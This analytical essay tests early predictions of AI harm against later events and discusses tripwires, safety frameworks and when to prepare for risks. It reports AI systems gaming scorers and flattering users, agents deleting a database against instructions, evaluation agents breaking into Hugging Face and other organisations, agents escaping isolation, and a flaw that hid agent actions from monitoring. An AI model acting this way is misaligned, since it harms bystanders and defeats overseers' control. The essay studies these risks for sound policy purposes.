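An accurate forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't establish whether it will harm anyone, so predictions of harm need a separate check. A fair check has to start from lists written before the events, and two early documents contain such lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways in which AI systems might cause accidents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how people might use AI to do harm deliberately, and covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

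Of the six harms in the table, help with biological weapons differs from the other five because Brundage and his co-authors discussed biology mainly as a field whose rules AI researchers might copy. The weapons risk became a central worry later.

| Harm | Early demonstration | Clear real case | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming an objective | By 2016, in video games | 2025, a flattering chatbot | Nobody has measured it |
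| Exceeding authority | 2024, in a hacking exercise | 2025, a deleted database | Break-ins at several organisations in 2026 |
| AI-run hacking | 2016, in a contest | 2025, an espionage campaign | A few successful break-ins |
| Help with biological weapons | 2025, on written tests | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Persuasion | By 2026, against expert persuaders | Reported use in political campaigns | No measured effect on an election |
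| Disinformation | 2017, face-swapped videos | 2022, a fake video of a president | Fraud and abuse, with no reliable totals |

These six probably make the two documents look more accurate than a full count would. Brundage and colleagues also imagined an assassin hiding a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a minister's face, and no publicly known attack resembles that. The accident list has proved more accurate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes real cases that fit three of the list's five problems.

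### Systems that game their objectives

Amodei and colleagues used the term *reward hacking* for cases in which a system scores highly in an easy way that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might turn off its camera instead of cleaning. This had already happened in simple forms. An automated design process meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Learning programs were also winning video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues predicted that such behaviour would become more common and more serious as systems grew more complex and acted over longer periods.

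Gaming the scoring of tasks has become common in advanced models, at least under some conditions. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a larger and more varied set. The models could read the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains most of the difference.

A milder case, and the clearest outside a laboratory, came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI partly blamed its use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of measure, which tracks success under ordinary conditions but stops doing so once a system optimises it strongly. The quick withdrawal also fits their view that developers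 of fairly simple systems could correct such problems without too much damage, though OpenAI published no estimate of the harm.

### Agents that exceed their authority

The same paper described *side effects*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The paper also suggested that a capable agent might tamper with whatever calculates its reward, though the agent might need to be quite sophisticated to do so dangerously.

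An early sign came in September 2024, when OpenAI described a test of its o1 model. The model was supposed to break into a practice server, but the server had failed to start, so the model got the answer from the system running the exercise instead. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. He recovered the data.

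The incidents of 2026 were more serious. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the incident combined both predictions, since the agents harmed a bystander while working on their score. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI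 didn't trace it to its own agents until July 20.

In September, Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations all began in evaluations, some of which asked the agents to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would break into a company. The 700 agents were also in contact with each other, so they can't be counted as 700 independent pieces of evidence. But the comparison with 2024 is worrying. The o1 model also went around its assigned task, but it could reach only the system running its own exercise, while the agents of 2026 could reach other companies. The tendency was visible for nearly two years before the harm, and growth in hacking ability probably made it dangerous, as the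 threshold version of the argument predicts.

Better models alone may not fix this. The Next Web reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs at the UK AI Security Institute, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hacking with little human help

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey they cited, 62% of attendees at the security conference Black Hat expected one within 12 months. There had been demonstrations, however. In a 2016 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, programs attacked each other while defending themselves, but the winner did poorly against human experts. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had also built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many targets clicked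 on a link.

*Phishing* means tricking people into handing over money or passwords. Convincing messages took research, so an attacker could send a crude message to millions of people or a convincing one to a few, and this trade-off had protected most people. The main concern was that AI could make it possible to send convincing messages to millions.

The best-known case of AI-run hacking came more than seven years later. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. If human labour was what limited the group, it could run five to ten times as many operations with the same number of people. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers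 down, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for them to check its account. This problem is general, because much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for AI in real attacks comes from analyses by AI companies. We also can't say whether the conference attendees were wrong about the 12 months, because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, an automated attack may look much the same to its victim whether or not it uses AI.

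The damage so far is far below the most vivid predicted scenario, in which criminals use AI to find software flaws and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. Even ten million payments would total €3 billion. AI's ability to find such flaws seems to have arrived a few years after the predicted five-year window.

### Help with biological weapons

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let unskilled people do things that had once required skill. Their example was a self-aiming rifle. Later researchers applied the idea to biology and worried that a novice with an AI model could do laboratory work that used to take a trained virologist.

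Written tests seemed to support predictions that AI would increase biological risk. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025), o3 scored 43.8% on questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had expected this ability to raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic fivefold. Language models also seemed to help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), those with the models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet.

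*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this carries over to a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

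*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast that 27% of participants with AI would succeed and 12% of those without, or about 21 people and nine. Both groups of participants did worse than forecast, and the group with AI fell much further short.

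The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people got through with AI than without it on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from those models is therefore quite possible, but one as large as the written tests suggested is unlikely.

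How long this will last depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practical skills, better answers from a model may not help much, and both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But an analysis of the trial's transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models could correct that fairly quickly.

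Beginners also seem to use only part of a model's capability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones. The rest comes from the novices' lack of skill in using the models, which someone could overcome, for instance with software that requires less skill.

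Developers' own findings on newer models are more worrying, but they concern well-resourced actors rather than novices. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. This could be true even if novices still fail in the laboratory. A trial like Hong and colleagues', run with 2026 models, would be far more informative about novices than another written test.

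Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that, as of February 2026, nobody had carried out a real biological attack with AI's help. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project on its own. This is only slightly reassuring, because biological attacks were extremely rare before AI too, and we would expect several years without one even if the risk had doubled.

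### Persuasion

Brundage and colleagues expected AI systems to work out who was most susceptible to a message and tailor it to them. In the first experiments, AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people and less persuasive than professional debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI had become more persuasive than expert humans. Their three experiments on opinions covered 16,088 text conversations with 4,055 people, who rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI.

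The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Before a second contest, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In that contest, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

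The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. So the AI seems to have been more persuasive because of how much information it produced, rather than because of the careful targeting that people feared in 2018. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

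In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. If 5% of a country's voters had one such conversation, the average opinion months later would have moved by about 0.1 points on the 100-point scale. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but it is hard to get people to argue with an AI for 14 minutes (the median in the first experiment) without paying them.

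Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but they don't cite any measured effect on an election. AI can already out-argue experts, but the political effect of this ability is unknown.

### Disinformation

In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing their report, Reddit users began posting pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. The report treated these "deepfakes" as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw, and predicted fake footage of politicians and automated false news.

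AI has been used to impersonate politicians and to assist covert influence operations, as predicted. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and he denied it almost immediately. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. OpenAI was judging the misuse of its own product, and it couldn't see operations that relied on other companies' models.

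The harm to individuals is easier to establish. In 2024 criminals took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by deceiving an employee on a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

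One likely reason for the difference is that false news was already easy to produce. Propagandists mainly struggled to get people's attention, and AI helps less with that. Fraudsters trying to deceive one employee and abusers trying to humiliate one person don't need to attract an audience.

### The warning about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics have since treated the episode as a false alarm.

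The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, one of the early critics, went to a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to argue, on Google's behalf, that OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that GPT-2 caused no damage, but that he had been "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was so incompetent, which gave no reason to expect later models to be harmless. The people who worried about later models were right.

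He now thinks that different harms begin at different levels of capability, which gives the threshold version of the argument several thresholds instead of one. In March 2025 he judged that large-scale phishing needed models not much better than existing ones. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models, mass unemployment needed considerably better ones, and help with a biological weapon needed better ones still.

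In Carlini's account, price matters as much as skill. Suppose a carefully researched phishing message brings in $5,000 from one target in 100, or $50 on average. The attack loses money if the research costs $200 of a criminal's time, but if a model does it for $2, the attack is worth sending to everyone, even if the messages are no better. Carlini puts the fall in the price of models at a hundredfold over three years, which would be enough to cause this change.

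His argument explains well why an early warning can be wrong about one model and right about its successors. It is harder to test as a prediction, because he predicted the order of the harms but gave few dates. Someone who repeats a warning about every new model will eventually be right if the harm ever comes. He also wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, a company whose founders share many of these concerns.

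### Why effects come later than capabilities

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation for the delay. It distinguishes between better AI methods, useful products built with them, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them.

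On this view, even widespread use of AI can have small effects at first. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to take even longer where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Figures for American businesses fit this account fairly well. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Half of firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by six points a year, or in less than three if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Either way, adoption is growing much more slowly than what models can do. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI for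 one small task the same as a firm that depends on it.

Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

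The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the workforce. The gap might exist because employers are giving beginners' tasks to AI while keeping experienced staff. But technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would hit young programmers hardest even without AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. It covered the first two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't rule out a later effect.

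Mass unemployment from AI has not arrived, and slow adoption is a good explanation. But the first effects may fall on a small group, and national figures would hide them by averaging over all workers.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow diffusion gives much less protection against misuse, because a criminal can skip most of the steps that delay a legitimate business. If one in ten million of those 700 million weekly users wanted to cause mass harm, that would be 70 people, and it would make no difference to them whether 22% or 80% of firms had adopted AI. Slow diffusion also gives much less protection against accidents with AI agents, since a single developer running one evaluation was enough to cause the break-in at Hugging Face.

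Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first. They would rather put the main defences at points an attack has to pass through, such as email filters, than rely on models that refuse to help. The biology trial supports their point about obstacles, since about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks. But an attacker who can keep trying can accept a high failure rate when each attempt costs little, as in phishing and often in hacking. Growing a virus is slower and more expensive, and each failure uses up materials.

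Developers have the least control over misuse of an *open model*, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, have been doubling about every four months, so the best open models can do tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models can. Brundage and colleagues had expected even less delay, because other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.

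Open models may take longer to catch up on a particular dangerous ability than on general test scores, especially if their makers tune them to do well on popular tests. Running the largest open models also takes expensive hardware, which would stop many individuals but not a state-backed group like the one Anthropic described. Even so, firms' use of AI rose by only four percentage points in eight months, twice the time an open model typically needs to catch up.

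## When to prepare for a risk of unknown date

The tipping-point argument alone isn't enough to show that preparation should begin now, though people who accept it usually draw that conclusion. Early preparation has drawbacks. Money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another, and a rule written before anyone understands a technology may be wrong.

A simple test weighs the two sides. Let *p* be the chance that the risk arrives within the lead time, which is how long it takes to put a safeguard in place. Let *D* be the loss that preparation would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of acting early, including the value of what people would learn by waiting. Starting now pays if

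*pD* > *C*

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies much the same test to AI safeguards. They should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting any benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a useful system as part of the cost.

### A four-year safeguard

Suppose the risk is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the median date is *m* years away, the chance that it arrives within *L* years is 1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*).

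| Lead time | 15-year median | 7-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 9% |
| 2 years | 9% | 18% |
| 4 years | 17% | 33% |
| 8 years | 31% | 55% |

If the median date for a risk is 15 years away, a safeguard started today that takes four years to put in place has a 17% chance of coming too late. If the median is seven years away, the chance is 33%. Halving the lead time to two years would cut that 33% to 18%, so having staff, plans and legal powers ready can help about as much as an extra eight years before the median date.

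Starting now is worthwhile if it would avert a loss about six times its cost at 17%, or three times its cost at 33%. Karnofsky looked for threats that could plausibly do more than $100 billion of damage. Suppose a new capability would bring a 10% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and preparation would halve that chance. *D* is then $5 billion, and starting now is worthwhile if it costs less than about $840 million with the 15-year median, or $1.6 billion with the 7-year median.

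This calculation assumes a constant yearly chance, so it contains no tipping point. Uncertainty about the date can justify preparing even without one. A median of 40 years still leaves a 7% chance of arrival within four years, which is enough reason to prepare if preparation is cheap and the loss would be large.

But the test overstates the benefit of acting early, because it treats a half-built safeguard as useful. If the safeguard does nothing until it is finished, a government that starts today still has no protection for four years. Starting today rather than four years from now therefore helps only if the risk arrives between year 4 and year 8. The chance of that is 14% with the longer median and 22% with the shorter one.

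Waiting can also be valuable. Suppose a government can choose between two designs for a $1 billion safeguard, only one of which works, and a year of research would show which. If it guesses now, it wastes the money half the time. A correct guess gives it a finished safeguard one year sooner, which matters only if the risk arrives during that year. With the 15-year median, the chance of that is 3.8%, so guessing is worthwhile only if the safeguard would avert a loss of more than about $27 billion. With the 7-year median, the threshold is $16 billion. Below those amounts, the government should do the research first. Doing the research is also a way of preparing, and the government would learn much less from a year in which nobody did it.

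### When the warning is shorter than the lead time

Many people would rather wait for a clear sign of danger than plan around an uncertain date. If a safeguard takes four years to prepare, waiting works only when the sign comes at least four years before the danger. If the sign comes seven months before, a government that waits for it will be unprotected for about three years and five months after the danger arrives, whatever the date. A tipping point makes waiting riskier because it shortens the warning.

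Seven months is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high".

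OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. The February classification was a precaution, so the earlier model may have been below High. If it was, the time between reaching High and reaching Critical was even shorter.

Laws usually take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. An amendment later moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In Illinois, audits begin in 2028. In the 40 months between August 2024 and December 2027, a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow about a thousandfold.

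This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the EU's high-risk duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and have little to do with hacking. Narrower laws can also pass faster. California enacted SB 53, which mostly requires AI developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents, within nine months of its introduction in January 2025. But lawmakers had already spent much of 2024 debating a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed.

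Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but a model below that limit can now be more capable than the rule's drafters expected if it uses extra computation when it answers.

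### Commitments that wait for a capability

One response is to agree on the action now and take it only when a particular capability appears. Karnofsky calls these agreements *if-then commitments*. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, which he calls a *tripwire*, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and delay the model if necessary. One example of a tripwire is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People don't have to agree on when the capability will arrive, and the main burden doesn't fall on anyone until it does.

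Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats that could remain very damaging even after people start to react. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to the first cases by investing in better detection.

A tripwire also needs a test that can show when a model has crossed it. Easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Karnofsky therefore proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one of these, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. The laboratory trial with novices came fairly close to this, but it took eight weeks, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared.

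The tripwire must also be far enough below the danger level to leave time to respond. If a risk becomes serious at a time horizon of 167 hours, as in the earlier example, and time horizons double every four months, a tripwire that gives one year's notice has to be at 21 hours. One that gives four years' notice has to be at about two and a half minutes, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023 by METR's measurements. Tripwires can therefore work for safeguards that take months, but safeguards that take years have to be started without one. These probably include some of the safeguards Karnofsky considers hardest, such as reliable ways to detect and counter an AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes.

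OpenAI's framework makes some allowance for this in its rules on AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if, for example, it lets the company achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety work needed for Critical.

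Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues' summary, from February 2026, shows how much the promised responses vary.

| Developer | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | Capability that could cause the public significant harm | No public release without suitable safeguards |
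| Nvidia | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed assessment and a committee's approval |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities | Stronger safeguards in high-risk scenarios |

Unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, these frameworks rarely put a number on how much risk is acceptable. No standard external audits check whether companies follow them.

### How the promises held up

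The commitments had some early success with biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers strengthened their safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. An early-warning sign should lead developers to act in this way, before they have proof.

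Promises to stop development have been less reliable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival overtakes it. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

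OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI also stopped some advanced training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until August 28. It classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later.

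This was less than the halt the framework describes, because smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. In OpenAI's favour, it slowed down before it was sure that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI also decides when to apply that label, and by the time it did, it had restarted the large run and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The tripwire may not have been the main cause of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the company denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the test results alone would have caused the pause.

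OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching its highest thresholds. A promise is weak if the company that made it can revise it just as it starts to matter, even though old definitions may well need revision. The 2025 version had also set out when OpenAI should stop, but not which safeguards for the Critical level it needed to have ready by then.

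The next pause came in September, after a security failure let a research model gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training.

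According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

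Short pauses can evidently help a company find and repair specific flaws, and they delay progress little. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. With a four-month doubling time, even a complete stop of that length would forgo only about 15% growth in the time horizon. But 25 days is very short compared with the years that harder safety research may need. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, although OpenAI has other filters behind it.

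By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pauses in training, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, as part of how the company paces its work. So a leading developer will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it may be less willing to do so under competitive pressure. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

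### Speculation, false alarms and present harms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to the whole approach. They argue that people speculate that AGI will probably exist, then treat this assumption as a fact that all policy must accept. They also think that precise-looking probabilities hide ignorance, because surveys of experts collect opinions about something that has never happened.

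Their criticism of the arithmetic is strongest against arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, which gives a result that outweighs any present concern. The preparation test doesn't require counting future generations, and the largest loss in the example above was $100 billion.

The probabilities are still guesses, but we can check how wrong they could be before the decision changes. If preparation would prevent losses a hundred times its cost, it is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, so people who disagree by decades about the date can still agree to start. If it would prevent losses only four times its cost, the chance must be above 25%. The medians of 15 and 7 years put the chance on opposite sides of 25%, and nobody knows enough to choose between them, so in such cases the guesses can't settle whether to prepare.

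Müller and Spielkamp are also right that the arrival of AGI depends on people's choices. The test allows for this, because slowing development lowers *p* and so counts as preparation. The pauses of 2026 show that developers can choose to slow down.

Preparing for a risk can also raise a false alarm. If the risk has a 17% chance of arriving within the four years, then about five times out of six it won't, and the people who prepared may look foolish. The public may then take the next warning less seriously, as the reaction to GPT-2 suggests.

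A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives the example of discrimination by machine-learning systems. The damage so far has been smaller than the research literature might have suggested, and he credits the researchers who exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. This is plausible, but the original fears may instead have been exaggerated, and he offers no measurement that would distinguish the two explanations. The safest preparations are those that would be useful even if the alarm proved false, such as repairing software flaws and protecting models from theft.

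The most common complaint is that focusing on distant risks draws attention away from present harms. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They argue that a focus on extinction lets companies seem responsible while avoiding accountability for what their products do now. Bengio and colleagues' review partly supports them, since it finds that company frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

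Lazar replies that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that only evidence can show whether one cause takes support from another. That is fair for public debate, but a regulator's budget and staff are limited. The preparation test can help divide them, because a harm that is already happening has a probability of one. Spending $1 billion to prevent $3 billion of fraud is better than spending it on a 17% chance of averting a $10 billion loss, which is worth $1.7 billion on average. Incident reporting and outside audits can help with both present harms and future risks.

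Foresight also has limits. Lazar suggests working within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, researchers can ask what hazards a plausible new capability would create without predicting how everything will turn out. He thinks this is most worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries may reach users quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. AI clearly meets most of these conditions, although Narayanan and Kapoor's work on slow diffusion casts doubt on whether discoveries will reach users quickly.

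Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming society lies within this horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He accepts that other experts disagree. If they are right, specific safeguards against it would be mostly guesswork, and it would be better to make general plans that people can adapt at short notice. With a median arrival time of seven years, a plan that cut the lead time from four years to one would lower the chance of responding too late from 33% to 9%.
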